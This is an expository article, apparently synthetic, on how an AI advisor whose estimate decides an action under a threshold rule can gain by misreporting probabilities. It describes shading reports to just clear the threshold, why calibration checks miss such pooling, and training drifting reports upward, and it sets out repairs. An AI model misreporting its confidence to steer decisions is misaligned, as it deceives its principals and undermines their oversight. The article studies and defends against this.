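# Incentives for an AI advisor to misreport probabilities when a threshold decides the action

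## The advisor, the threshold and the accuracy score

A simple way to use an AI system in a decision is to ask it how likely a proposed action is to succeed. The action goes ahead if the estimate reaches a fixed threshold, and not otherwise. A software company might release a code change when an AI reviewer gives it at least an 80% chance of working. Doctors use the same kind of rule when they offer a biopsy to patients whose estimated cancer risk is above a set percentage.

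The threshold rule is only as good as the probability it uses, so whoever trains or runs the system will often score it for accuracy as well. The reported probability then determines both whether the action is taken and, once the outcome is known, the system's score. If the system or its training favours one of the two decisions, the system can gain more by reporting a false probability than a true one. A small literature in economics and computer science, which began with human experts and has recently turned to AI, covers when this happens and what people who rely on the system can do about it.

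### The setting

The advisor is the system that states the probability, and the principal is the person or body that sets the rule and bears its consequences. The advisor's belief, p, is its own probability that the action will succeed. Its report, r, is the probability it states, which may differ from p. The rule is to act if r is at or above the threshold, t. The principal sees the report and later the outcome, but never the belief.

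The model comes from Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), which was about human experts. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), Lovén and Tarkoma apply it to the oversight of AI agents. They also allow softer rules, which turn each report into a probability that the action goes ahead. Any such function is an approval rule, and a threshold is an approval rule whose probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a cutoff. Two simplifying assumptions hold for now: the outcome becomes known whether or not the action goes ahead, and the decision does not change the chance of success. A rain forecast used to decide whether to hold a picnic meets both.

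Where the threshold should sit depends on what the principal stands to gain and lose. Suppose the principal receives u_s if the action goes ahead and succeeds, u_f if it goes ahead and fails, and u_d if it does not go ahead, with u_s the largest and u_f the smallest. Acting on a proposal whose chance of success is p is worth p·u_s + (1 − p)·u_f on average. Not acting is worth u_d. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability, at which the principal is indifferent:

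b = (u_d − u_f) / (u_s − u_f)

If a code change earns the company 1 when it works, loses 4 when it breaks something, and earns 0 when it never goes live, then b = (0 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.8. Acting earns 5p − 4 on average, so a change with a 90% chance of working gains 0.5 and one with a 70% chance loses 0.5. If the advisor is honest, no threshold is better for the company than t = 0.8.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, which here is four to one. Medical statisticians use the same relation in reverse, inferring the ratio from the threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a man would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, and refuse it below that. His choice implies that he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This weighing is subjective, as *Decision curve analysis revisited*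 (2011) points out, and will vary between clinicians and between patients.

The numbers also appear in the training and testing of language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model, with each question, that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 80% sure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the penalty instead. If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ).

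### What each side supplies

In those schemes the model both assesses the odds and makes the decision. Under a threshold rule, the advisor supplies only the probability. The threshold reflects the principal's values, and the principal can change it without modifying the advisor.

One report can therefore serve people who want different things. The software company declines when it hears that the program has a 0.7 probability of working. A hobbyist who would lose as much from a broken program as they would gain from a working one has a break-even point of 0.5, and goes ahead. If the advisor had said only "don't", the hobbyist could not have known that the advice was based on someone else's losses. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make the general point in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that a choice made under one payoff scheme can mislead people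 who interpret it under another, whereas a belief can still be used under a different scheme if the payment for it is of the right kind.

Having the principal compare r with t is also practical, because teaching a model to apply a threshold by itself has proved difficult. He and colleagues found that a model trained with an earlier method declined to answer about equally often whatever confidence level the prompt set. Their own method did better: as the level rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions a small model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from roughly 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% in the prompt. A principal who makes the comparison can change t at will without training the model to respond to it.

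Philosophers have long asked whether beliefs and values can be separated this cleanly. Even if they can, the arrangement works only if r equals p.

### Paying for an honest number

The principal cannot inspect p, but can pay the advisor an amount that depends on r and on whether the action succeeds. A scoring rule is any such payment S(r, y), where y is 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a model in training, the payment is a reward that shapes its later behaviour.

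Some natural-looking payments fail to encourage honest reports. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a weather forecaster who earns the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, she expects to earn 0.54. If she reports a 100% chance of sun, she expects to earn 0.7, so the payment encourages her to exaggerate.

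A scoring rule is proper if stating one's belief always maximises the expected payment, that is, if for every p and r

p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0) ≥ p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = p. A flat fee is proper, since no report earns more than the truth, but it gives the advisor no reason to tell the truth. Paying the advisor a share of the principal's payoff has a milder form of the same defect. With t = b = 0.8, an advisor that believes the probability is 0.95 wants the principal to act, but it earns as much from reporting 0.81 as from reporting 0.95.

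The Brier score is the most familiar strictly proper rule. It charges (r − y)², the squared gap between report and outcome. An advisor with belief p expects a charge of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right is the same whatever the advisor reports. The first is the price of a false report, and it vanishes only at r = p. An advisor that believes 0.7 expects a charge of 0.21 if it says 0.7 and 0.22 if it says 0.8, so the false report costs it one hundredth of a point. Doubling the distance from the truth quadruples the price, which also means that small departures are almost free. (Some definitions, Neyman's among them, add up the squared gaps for success and for failure, which doubles every figure.)

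Other strictly proper rules share this structure. Take a strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning one whose graph bends upwards throughout, like a bowl. Draw the tangent to the graph at r. Pay the advisor the height of that tangent at 1 if the action succeeds, and its height at 0 if the action fails. An advisor with belief p then expects the height of the tangent at p, which is G(r) + G′(r)(p − r). An honest report puts the point of contact at p itself and earns G(p). Since the curve lies above each of its tangents everywhere except at the point of contact, any other report earns less, and the shortfall is

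D_G(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

This gap is the Bregman divergence of G. For the Brier score, G(x) = x² and the gap is (r − p)². For the log score, G(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), and the payment is ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure. A false report then lowers the expected payment by p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an advisor whose belief is 0.7, the expected losses under the two scores are as follows.

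| Report | Price under the Brier score | Price under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.090 | unlimited |

The columns are in different units, so only their shapes can be compared. The Brier penalty for misreporting reaches at most 0.09, while the log penalty has no upper limit because a failure after the advisor reports certain success is penalized infinitely.

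Developers already train models on such scores. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence in each answer and added a Brier term to the usual reward for being right. On one set of questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on the usual reward alone. The forecasting agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) also learn mainly from the Brier score.

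Strict properness, however, only determines which report would score best, and training may not find that report. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained one model on five strictly proper scores in turn, with the rest of the setup unchanged. The resulting forecasters differed even though all five scores have the same ideal report. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 0.110 before training, and afterwards ranged from 0.043 for the log score to 0.095 for a score that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison rests on a single training run per score, so the ranking may not be stable.

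### Wrong, badly calibrated, or dishonest

Suppose an advisor reports 0.9, the action goes ahead, and it fails. The failure alone is no evidence of a fault, since one in ten such actions should fail. But suppose the evidence really supported 0.7. If the advisor believed 0.9, it made an honest error. If it believed 0.7 and reported 0.9 to get the action past the threshold, it was shading, which means reporting something other than its belief in order to change the decision. In both cases, the advisor's Brier score is worse by 0.04 on average. Neyman interprets the Bregman divergence both ways, as the expected loss of a liar and as the expected loss of a sincere but mistaken forecaster. The principal therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the advisor made an honest error or was shading.

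Calibration is a property of an advisor's record, not of any single report. In the usual definition, which *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) states formally, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability it announces, the event happens in that fraction of cases. An advisor is badly calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen only 70% of the time, though its reports may still be sincere. Ordinary training can unintentionally make a model badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues point out that a reward based only on whether an answer is right is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and they cite studies in which initially well-calibrated models became overconfident under reinforcement learning.

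Lovén and Tarkoma call a single report "calibrated" when it equals the reporter's belief, and they warn that they do not mean the word in its long-run sense. "Honest" is a less ambiguous word for such a report.

An advisor can also be perfectly calibrated without making a single honest report. Suppose it correctly believes that, of 100 code changes, half have a 0.95 chance of working and half have a 0.65 chance, but it reports the average, 0.8, for every change. About 80 of the changes work, so the reports are calibrated. But with the threshold t at 0.8, every change goes live. The better 50 gain the company 0.75 each on average and the worse 50 lose it 0.75 each, so the expected total gain is zero. Honest reports would have stopped the worse half and left a gain of 37.5. A check on calibration alone will not detect the misreporting, because the understated and overstated reports average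 out.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a forecaster who, like the advisor, wants to influence a decision and must pass a calibration test. Coarse forecasts pass the test as well as truthful ones do, but the Brier score distinguishes the two. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example of two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0 and the second has 1/4, where lower is better.

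Rewarding the advisor directly for calibration would make matters worse. On the calibration measures that existed before *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always reports the average does at least as well as an honest one, and sometimes better. Honest reports spread over many values with few outcomes behind each, so sampling noise makes the observed frequencies differ from the reports. A constant report pools all the outcomes, so most of this noise cancels.

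### What it means for a model to prefer a decision

In Boutilier's running example, a company asks a division head how likely it is that a new product will be in demand. The division head gains influence if the company develops the product, and so has an obvious interest in the decision.

An AI advisor can "prefer" one of the two decisions merely in the sense that it tends to bring that decision about more often than its beliefs alone would. This tendency may come from explicit aims, if the model has any, or from what training happened to reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, a guess is never worse than abstaining and usually better, so a model that developers tune for these tests will lean towards answering, even though nobody gave it a wish to answer. An advisor could come to favour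 action in much the same way. If its trainers reward finished tasks, and only approved proposals can be finished, then only reports that clear the threshold can earn that reward.

Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, defends this way of speaking. Treating a predictor as though it maximised whatever its training rewards is a minimal model that assumes nothing about the system's inner workings. The model is an approximation, as the uneven results of Turtel and colleagues suggest. "Belief" should be read just as minimally, as the probability the advisor would state if only accuracy counted.

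Changing the threshold can help to distinguish an advisor's leaning from a mistake. Honest and overconfident reports both depend only on the evidence, so they should stay the same when the threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.6. A report that the advisor shades to clear the threshold should move with it. This test can fail, because a model trained only with a threshold of 0.8 may have learned to report 0.8 and may keep doing so after the threshold changes.

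Two quantities describe the pull on the advisor. The stake, γ, is what it gains from the decision itself, apart from its accuracy score. The accuracy weight, β, is how heavily the score counts. Under the Brier score, and leaving out the part of the charge that no report can alter, an advisor that favours action receives

−β(r − p)² + γ if r ≥ t, and −β(r − p)² if r < t.

When γ is zero, the advisor does best by reporting its belief honestly, whatever that belief is, but if γ is positive, an advisor whose belief is just below t does better by misreporting it.

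## When a preferred decision is worth a false report

### The beliefs that move to the threshold

If an advisor favours action and its belief is already at or above t, an honest report triggers the action at no cost in accuracy, so the advisor has no reason to misreport. If its belief is below t, it has two reports to compare. The honest one costs nothing but forgoes the stake. Of the reports that trigger the action, t itself is the cheapest, because the price β(r − p)² rises with every step away from p. Reporting t leaves the advisor with γ − β(t − p)², which is better than honesty exactly when

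t − √(γ/β) < p < t.

The condition is a special case of Boutilier's model. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives it for AI agents that must report enough confidence before they may act.

Suppose γ/β is 0.01 and the software company's threshold is 0.8. The square root of γ/β is 0.1, so the advisor reports 0.8 for every belief between 0.7 and 0.8, and reports every other belief honestly. At exactly 0.7, it is indifferent between reporting 0.7 and 0.8.

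Suppose the advisor's beliefs are correct and spread evenly from 0 to 1. With honest reports, the company releases only the changes above 0.8. Each earns 5p − 4 on average, which comes to 0.1 per proposal when rejected proposals count as zero. Shading adds the changes between 0.7 and 0.8, which lose money on average and reduce earnings by 0.025 per proposal, a quarter of what the company would earn with honest reports.

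If the advisor's beliefs are evenly spread, the company's loss from misreporting is proportional to γ/β. When this ratio is 0.04, the advisor starts inflating its reports at a belief of 0.6. The loss reaches 0.1, and the company would do just as well by rejecting every change. When the ratio is 0.64, the advisor reports 0.8 even for hopeless changes, so the company releases them all and loses 1.5 per change on average.

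### What pooling hides

A tenth of all reports are now exactly 0.8. This is called pooling, because different beliefs lead to the same report and readers can't tell which belief is behind it. The average chance of success in the pool is 0.75, so these reports are too high by 0.05 on average. Subtracting 0.05 would correct the average, but it would not separate changes with a 0.71 chance of success from those with a 0.79 chance.

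False reports aimed at one company's threshold also take information away from others who use the same reports. Suppose a second company gains 1 from a working change and loses 3 from a broken one, so its break-even probability is 0.75. With honest reports, it would accept the better half of the changes between 0.7 and 0.8 and refuse the rest. With pooled reports, it must accept or refuse them all, and its expected gain is zero either way.

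Detecting inflated probabilities takes many outcomes. Lovén and colleagues show that the number needed scales with the inverse square of the overstatement's size, except when the reports are close to 0 or 1. Telling a true success rate of 75% from a reported 80%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes roughly 750 outcomes. Detecting an overstatement half as large takes about four times as many.

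The cluster of identical reports is easier to spot. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that honest reports of smoothly spread beliefs would not cluster at one value. But a cluster at 0.8 is weak evidence of misreporting by itself, since an honest advisor may round to the nearest tenth.

### Why small lies pay

The stake is the same however far the advisor moves its report, but the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the distance. If the advisor's belief is 0.79, reporting 0.8 carries a penalty of one hundredth of the stake. The penalty rises to a quarter of the stake from a belief of 0.75, and to four times the stake from 0.6. Misreporting is therefore worthwhile only when a small change to the report is enough to cross the threshold.

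No accuracy weight, however large, eliminates shading, because any positive stake exceeds the penalty for a small enough lie. The exception is an advisor whose beliefs and reports both come only in whole percentages. The penalty for its smallest possible lie is 0.0001β, so a smaller stake doesn't change its report. Because of the square root, the principal has to quadruple the accuracy weight to halve the width of the interval.

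However, the harm falls faster than the width of the interval. A change with a 0.79 chance of working is so close to break-even that it loses the company only 0.05 on average. As the interval narrows, the company makes fewer mistakes and loses less on each, so halving the width cuts the loss to a quarter.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in communication between people. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) assumes that a sender loses least by telling the truth and that each further step away from it adds a larger loss than the last. In the equilibria it analyses, the sender almost always exaggerates, and senders with the most favourable information pool on the highest messages. The receiver expects exaggeration and discounts for it, so even a sender with good news must exaggerate to be believed. A fixed threshold does not adjust for exaggeration. The advisor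 needs only to reach t and gains nothing by going further, so reports pool at t and beliefs above t are reported accurately. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies a platform that sends probability forecasts to a customer and incurs a penalty when they depart from the truth. The smaller the penalty, the further apart the forecasts are and the less the customer responds to them.

### Preferring inaction, and other scores

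An advisor may also favour inaction. A code reviewer would tend to do so if its training penalised every bug that reached users but ignored useful changes that never went live. Such an advisor gains by reporting just under t when its belief is between t and t + √(γ/β). With the same numbers as before, and reports in whole percentages, the reviewer reports 79% for beliefs from 0.8 to almost 0.9. The company misses good changes instead of releasing bad ones, and the loss is again about 0.025 per proposal.

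An earlier version of Boutilier's paper has an example of this kind. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low enough, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. By overstating the chance of rain, the forecaster understates the chance that a ceremony in the park will go well.

The log score gives a different interval. For an advisor that favours action, moving from p to 0.8 costs β times p ln(p/0.8) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.2). At the same ratio γ/β = 0.01, this equals the stake at about p = 0.742, so inflation starts there and not at 0.7. Most of the difference is a matter of units. Close to the threshold, the price of a false report is approximately

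½ β G″(t)(t − p)²,

where G is the convex function behind the score and G″ measures how sharply it bends. For the Brier score G″ is 2 everywhere, while for the log score it is 1/(t(1 − t)), or 6.25 at t = 0.8. If the principal multiplied the Brier score by 3.125 to match, inflation would start at about 0.743.

The scores differ more at extreme thresholds, where the log score curves much more sharply. At t = 0.99, the advisor starts inflating its report when its true belief is about 0.933 under the rescaled Brier score and 0.973 under the log score. The log score therefore narrows the interval in which the advisor inflates, but doesn't eliminate it.

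### With no accuracy score

Without an accuracy score, β is zero and false reports carry no penalty. An advisor with a fixed stake in action then reports 0.8 or more whatever it believes, so the report carries no information. Economists call messages that carry no penalty and can't be checked cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium such messages reveal at most which of several ranges the sender's information falls in, and reveal more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

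The advisor might instead report honestly to protect its reputation. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who either does a task herself or pays an AI agent a fee to attempt it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent reports high or low confidence, and it may be honest or care only about fees. The user does not know which, but she considers what happened in the first round when deciding whether to hire the agent in the second.

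Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this two-round game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. An agent that expected to fail could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. An agent that expects to fail may instead report low confidence to protect its reputation, because the user sees how well it performs only if she hires it.

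### An advisor that only disagrees about the threshold

The analysis so far also applies to an unselfish advisor. Suppose the advisor cares about the company's users and thinks the company is too cautious. It believes a broken change does 1.5 times as much harm as a working change does good, while the company believes it does four times as much. The advisor's break-even probability is therefore 0.6. It values action at k(p − 0.6), where k measures how much it cares about the decision relative to its score. Action is then worth 0.4k if the change works and −0.6k if it fails.

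This advisor never pushes a change that it considers harmful. When its belief is between 0.6 and 0.8, however, it wants to release a change that an honest report would block. It inflates if

k(p − 0.6) > β(0.8 − p)².

With k/β = 0.1, both sides equal 0.01β at p = 0.7. The advisor therefore reports 0.8 for beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8, and reports its true belief otherwise. It makes the same reports as the advisor with a fixed stake, and the company loses the same 0.025 per proposal.

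The two advisors behave differently when accuracy counts for less. If β falls to a tenth of its value, the advisor with a fixed stake inflates its report when its true estimate is about 0.48 or higher, while the well-meaning one does so only from about 0.63. Even if accuracy counted for nothing, the well-meaning advisor would not inflate estimates below 0.6, and its own threshold would then decide the action instead of the company's.

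An advisor who is more cautious than the principal can also have a reason to shade its reports. With a break-even probability of 0.9 and the same ratio k/β = 0.1, the advisor would report just under 0.8 for beliefs from 0.8 to about 0.86. A doctor might similarly mislead a patient who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer. If the doctor thinks the cutoff should be 10% and estimates the risk at 15%, saying "20%" leads the patient to accept the biopsy, which the doctor thinks is best. The doctor has no financial interest in the procedure, but the false report takes away the patient's power to weigh the harms.

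Boutilier's model covers both kinds of motive because the expert's stake may depend on the outcome as well as the decision. In the running example, the division head loses power if the company develops the product and it fails. She therefore has her own break-even probability, which may differ from the company's.

Arghal and colleagues also stress that the motive need not be malicious or deliberately designed. They point to studies in which training on human feedback led models to manipulate or flatter users. The principal's loss depends on the size of the stake, not on whether the advisor means well.

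### Why any varying bonus breaks honesty

The principal could replace the threshold with a softer approval rule, q(r), that rises gradually with the report. Any such rule adds an expected bonus of γq(r) to the advisor's accuracy score. If the bonus is smooth and depends only on the report, honest reporting remains optimal only when the bonus is the same for every report.

To prove this, take a strictly proper score built from a strictly convex function G, as in the tangent construction. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, show that every proper score has this form, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite payments. Let G be twice differentiable, include the accuracy weight β in it, and let h(r) be a bonus with a continuous derivative. An advisor with belief p expects

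G(r) + G′(r)(p − r) + h(r).

The derivative with respect to r is

G″(r)(p − r) + h′(r).

If honesty is optimal for a belief p strictly between 0 and 1, this derivative must be zero at r = p. The first term is zero there, so h′(p) = 0. If honesty is optimal for every such belief, then h′ is zero everywhere and h is constant. Conversely, a constant bonus adds the same amount whatever the report, so it doesn't change which report is best.

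Lovén and colleagues state the result in this form and say it follows from classical work on scoring rules. Lovén and Tarkoma credit its core to Boutilier. An approval rule that ignores the report would satisfy the result's condition but would not screen out any bad proposals.

The proof assumes smoothness, so it does not directly cover a threshold, where the decision jumps. The earlier comparison does cover this case. The expected score lost by reporting t instead of p shrinks to zero as p approaches t, so an advisor whose belief is close enough below the threshold will always report t instead. The theorem also does not cover bonuses that depend on both the outcome and the report, which some remedies add to offset the advisor's stake.

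### How far a gradual rule moves the report

Under a gradual rule and the Brier score, the advisor maximises −β(r − p)² + γq(r). It raises its report until the next small step costs as much in accuracy as it gains in approval, which happens where 2β(r − p) = γq′(r). When the stake is small, q′(r) is close to q′(p), and the best report is approximately

r ≈ p + γq′(p)/(2β).

The shift in the advisor's report is γq′(p)/(βG″(p)), so it is proportional to the slope of the approval rule, q′(p), at the advisor's belief p. Under the quadratic score, G″(p) is 2. Under the log score, the shift is γq′(p)p(1 − p)/β, which for a given slope is smaller when the belief is near 0 or 1.

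For example, the S-shaped rule q(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − 0.8)/0.05)) approves 12% of proposals reported at 0.7, half of those at 0.8 and 88% of those at 0.9. With γ/β = 0.01, the best reports under this rule are as follows.

| Belief | Report under a sharp threshold | Report under the gradual rule, by the formula | Report under the gradual rule, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
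| 0.72 | 0.800 | 0.734 | 0.737 |
| 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.909 |

Under the gradual rule, the advisor lies more often but by smaller amounts. Even an advisor with a belief of 0.9 exaggerates, since a higher report still raises its chance of approval. Different beliefs lead to different reports, so a principal who knew the stake could infer the belief from the report. The principal can't do this under a threshold rule when advisors with different beliefs all report the threshold value.

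The formula is only reliable when the stake is small relative to the steepness of the rule. If the approval curve is five times as steep, the formula gives a report of 0.753 for a belief of 0.75. The best report is about 0.817, because the advisor now does better by moving its report past the steep part of the curve, much as it would move its report to a sharp threshold.

### How training can produce the shift

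An advisor can learn to misreport without working out that it benefits from doing so. Language models give varying answers when sampled repeatedly, and reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that earn more reward. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.65 and its reports vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 7% of them will exceed a threshold of 0.8 by chance and earn the reward for the preferred decision. Training strengthens whatever produced those reports, so the average report drifts upwards.

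The scatter makes a sharp threshold act like a gradual rule, since moving the centre up a little makes approval a little more likely. With γ/β = 0.01, the drift stops at about 0.657. An advisor that chose its report exactly would have honestly reported 0.65, because the threshold is too far away to justify a false report. Lovén and colleagues prove that under the Brier score, with any positive stake, this kind of training does not come to rest at honest reporting if the scatter has a certain regular shape, such as a normal distribution. Their result establishes the direction of the shift, which can be too small to notice. In a selection experiment with language models, they also found that reports bunched just above the threshold.

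### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues extend the analysis to an agent that chooses what to propose as well as what to report. They call an agent fully helpful if it always proposes the most valuable action, fully calibrated if every report equals its belief, and fully autonomous if every proposal goes ahead without human approval. They prove that no agent can be all three if, on some tasks, the most valuable action's chance of success is below the threshold.

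On such a task, an agent that is both fully helpful and fully calibrated proposes the most valuable action but reports a probability below the threshold. The rule then blocks the proposal, so the agent is not fully autonomous.

Under a sharp threshold, the agent can meet any two of the goals by giving up the third. It can propose the best action, report honestly and accept that a human will sometimes have to decide. It can propose the best action and inflate its report. Or it can report honestly and propose a safer action that clears the threshold, if one exists.

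The theorem assumes that every report must be honest. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that long-run calibration is compatible with the other two goals whenever the agent's average success rate clears the threshold, because the agent can report that average every time, as in the earlier example of 100 code changes. The theorem also does not show that oversight must fail. The threshold is meant to block proposals with too low a chance of success, so a principal has little reason to want full autonomy on those tasks. The problem arises when training rewards the agent for getting its proposals approved.

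In this model, the stake grows with the value of the proposed action, so the agent inflates its reported probability over a wider range of beliefs when the action is more valuable. If one action is four times as valuable as another, its range is twice as wide.

The agent has another reason to choose the third option, proposing something safer, that the model does not include. Suppose it can propose a large rewrite with a 0.75 chance of working, or a small patch with a 0.95 chance that is worth less to the company. Even with honest reports, the expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 for the rewrite and 0.0475 for the patch, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to forecast. This difference did not matter while the proposal was fixed, but once the agent chooses the proposal, it favors the patch by 0.14, which is fourteen times the stake in the running example. Lovén and colleagues assume that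 the agent always proposes the most valuable action, and leave open what happens when it can adjust both the proposal and the report. An agent that responded to this incentive would propose less useful work but report honestly, so checking its reports would not reveal the problem.

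## Repairs when the advisor's stake is known

If the company knows what its advisor gains from a release, it can charge the advisor that amount for every release, which makes honest reports best for the advisor. Alternatively, it can leave the gain in place and set the threshold far enough above the break-even probability that inflated reports lead only to releases the company would want anyway. Some reports will still be false, but the company makes the same decisions as if it could see the advisor's beliefs.

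In the running example, the break-even probability b is 0.8, γ/β is 0.01, and the advisor's beliefs are correct and evenly spread. Honest reports would earn the company 0.1 per proposal, and shading reduces this by 0.025.

### Charging for the action

Boutilier uses the term compensation rule for a payment that takes the expert's own interest into account. Let v(r, y) be what the advisor gains from the decision that report r brings about, if the outcome is y. The rule pays

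C(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r) − v(r, y),

where G is convex and includes the accuracy weight. The first two terms are the proper score from the tangent construction, and the last deducts the advisor's gain. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal for every belief exactly when it has this form. If G is strictly convex, no other report does as well.

The advisor's total reward is the payment plus the gain v(r, y) from the decision. The two v terms cancel, leaving an ordinary proper score. Conversely, if honesty is optimal under some payment, then the payment plus the gain is a proper score, which must have the tangent form. Subtracting the gain gives the formula above.

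In the running example, a release is worth γ to the advisor whatever the outcome, so the company should charge the advisor γ for each release. An advisor with a belief of 0.75 that reports 0.8 now gains γ from the release, loses γ to the charge, and loses 0.0025β in expected accuracy, so it does better by reporting 0.75. The threshold stays at 0.8, and the company earns the full 0.1 per proposal.

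If the advisor's gain from a release depends on the outcome, the deduction must depend on it too. The well-meaning advisor from the previous section values a release at 0.4k if the change works and −0.6k if it fails. The company would charge that advisor 0.4k after a success and pay it 0.6k after a failure. The payment offsets a loss that the advisor already counts, rather than rewarding the failure.

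Lovén and Tarkoma prove a matching result for all approval rules, including gradual ones. Every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus γ times the probability of approval. Switching to a different proper score therefore can't replace the charge. The company doesn't have to announce its threshold, because it can promise to deduct whatever the advisor gains from the company's decision.

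### What the advisor needs to be paid

A charge can leave the advisor worse off than if it had said nothing. Boutilier sets out two conditions for an expert to take part willingly. Under weak participation, an honest expert never expects to lose money on the payment. Under strong participation, she also never does better by staying silent, whatever she thinks the principal would do without her advice.

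Suppose γ is 1 and β is 100, and the company adds a fixed fee to the Brier score and the charge. An honest advisor with a belief of 0.5 expects a Brier charge of 25, the highest for any belief, so weak participation requires a fee of 25. But this advisor may suspect that the company would release the change without a report. Silence would then be worth 1 to the advisor, while an honest report with a fee of 25 would be worth 0, so strong participation requires a fee of 26.

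Most of that fee makes up for the Brier charge, so the company can reduce the fee by lowering the accuracy weight, β. Once the charge has cancelled the stake exactly, any positive β makes honest reporting the advisor's best choice. With β at 4, a fee of 2 would be enough. But a low β gives little protection if the company has misjudged the stake.

Boutilier concludes that a principal should seek forecasts from experts whose interests largely match its own, whose stake is small compared with its own, or whom it can require to answer. A developer can usually require a model in training to give a report in every episode. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which report earns the most.

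### Raising the threshold

Lovén and Tarkoma leave the payment alone and change the rule. Under the Brier score, the principal should act only on reports of at least

t* = b + √(γ/β),

which is 0.9 in the running example. At this threshold, an advisor whose belief is exactly 0.8 is indifferent, because reporting 0.9 costs β(0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01β, which is exactly what the release is worth to it. The other beliefs fall into three ranges.

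- **Below 0.8.** Reporting 0.9 costs more than the release is worth. The advisor reports honestly and the company blocks the change.
- **Between 0.8 and 0.9.** Reporting 0.9 costs less than the release is worth. The advisor reports 0.9 and the company releases a change that it should release.
- **0.9 and above.** An honest report already clears the threshold, so the advisor has no reason to misreport.

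The table compares the two repairs with the original rule.

| Belief | Threshold 0.8, no charge | Threshold 0.8, charge of γ | Threshold 0.9, no charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | reports 0.65, blocked | reports 0.65, blocked | reports 0.65, blocked |
| 0.75 | reports 0.80, released | reports 0.75, blocked | reports 0.75, blocked |
| 0.85 | reports 0.85, released | reports 0.85, released | reports 0.90, released |
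| 0.95 | reports 0.95, released | reports 0.95, released | reports 0.95, released |

With the threshold at 0.9, the company again earns 0.1 per proposal. As under the old threshold, a tenth of the reports are false, and the false ones are too high by 0.05 on average. But the advisor now inflates reports only for changes worth releasing.

The argument doesn't depend on how the advisor's beliefs are distributed. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this with the reserve price in an auction, the lowest bid a seller will accept, which depends on how much buyers are typically willing to pay. The company needs to know b, γ/β and the scoring rule, but not how many of the proposals are good.

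If the advisor favours inaction, the company lowers the threshold to 0.7 by the same reasoning. The advisor then reports just under 0.7 when its belief is between 0.7 and 0.8, but the company should block those changes anyway.

For scores other than the Brier score, the threshold t* solves β·D_G(b, t*) = γ, where D_G is the penalty for a false report per unit of accuracy weight. Under the log score, the threshold in the running example is about 0.852. Using the Brier formula with a different score gives the wrong threshold. For a score built from G(x) = x² + x³/2, with b = 0.4 and γ/β = 0.09, Lovén and Tarkoma calculate a threshold of 0.622, whereas the Brier formula gives 0.7.

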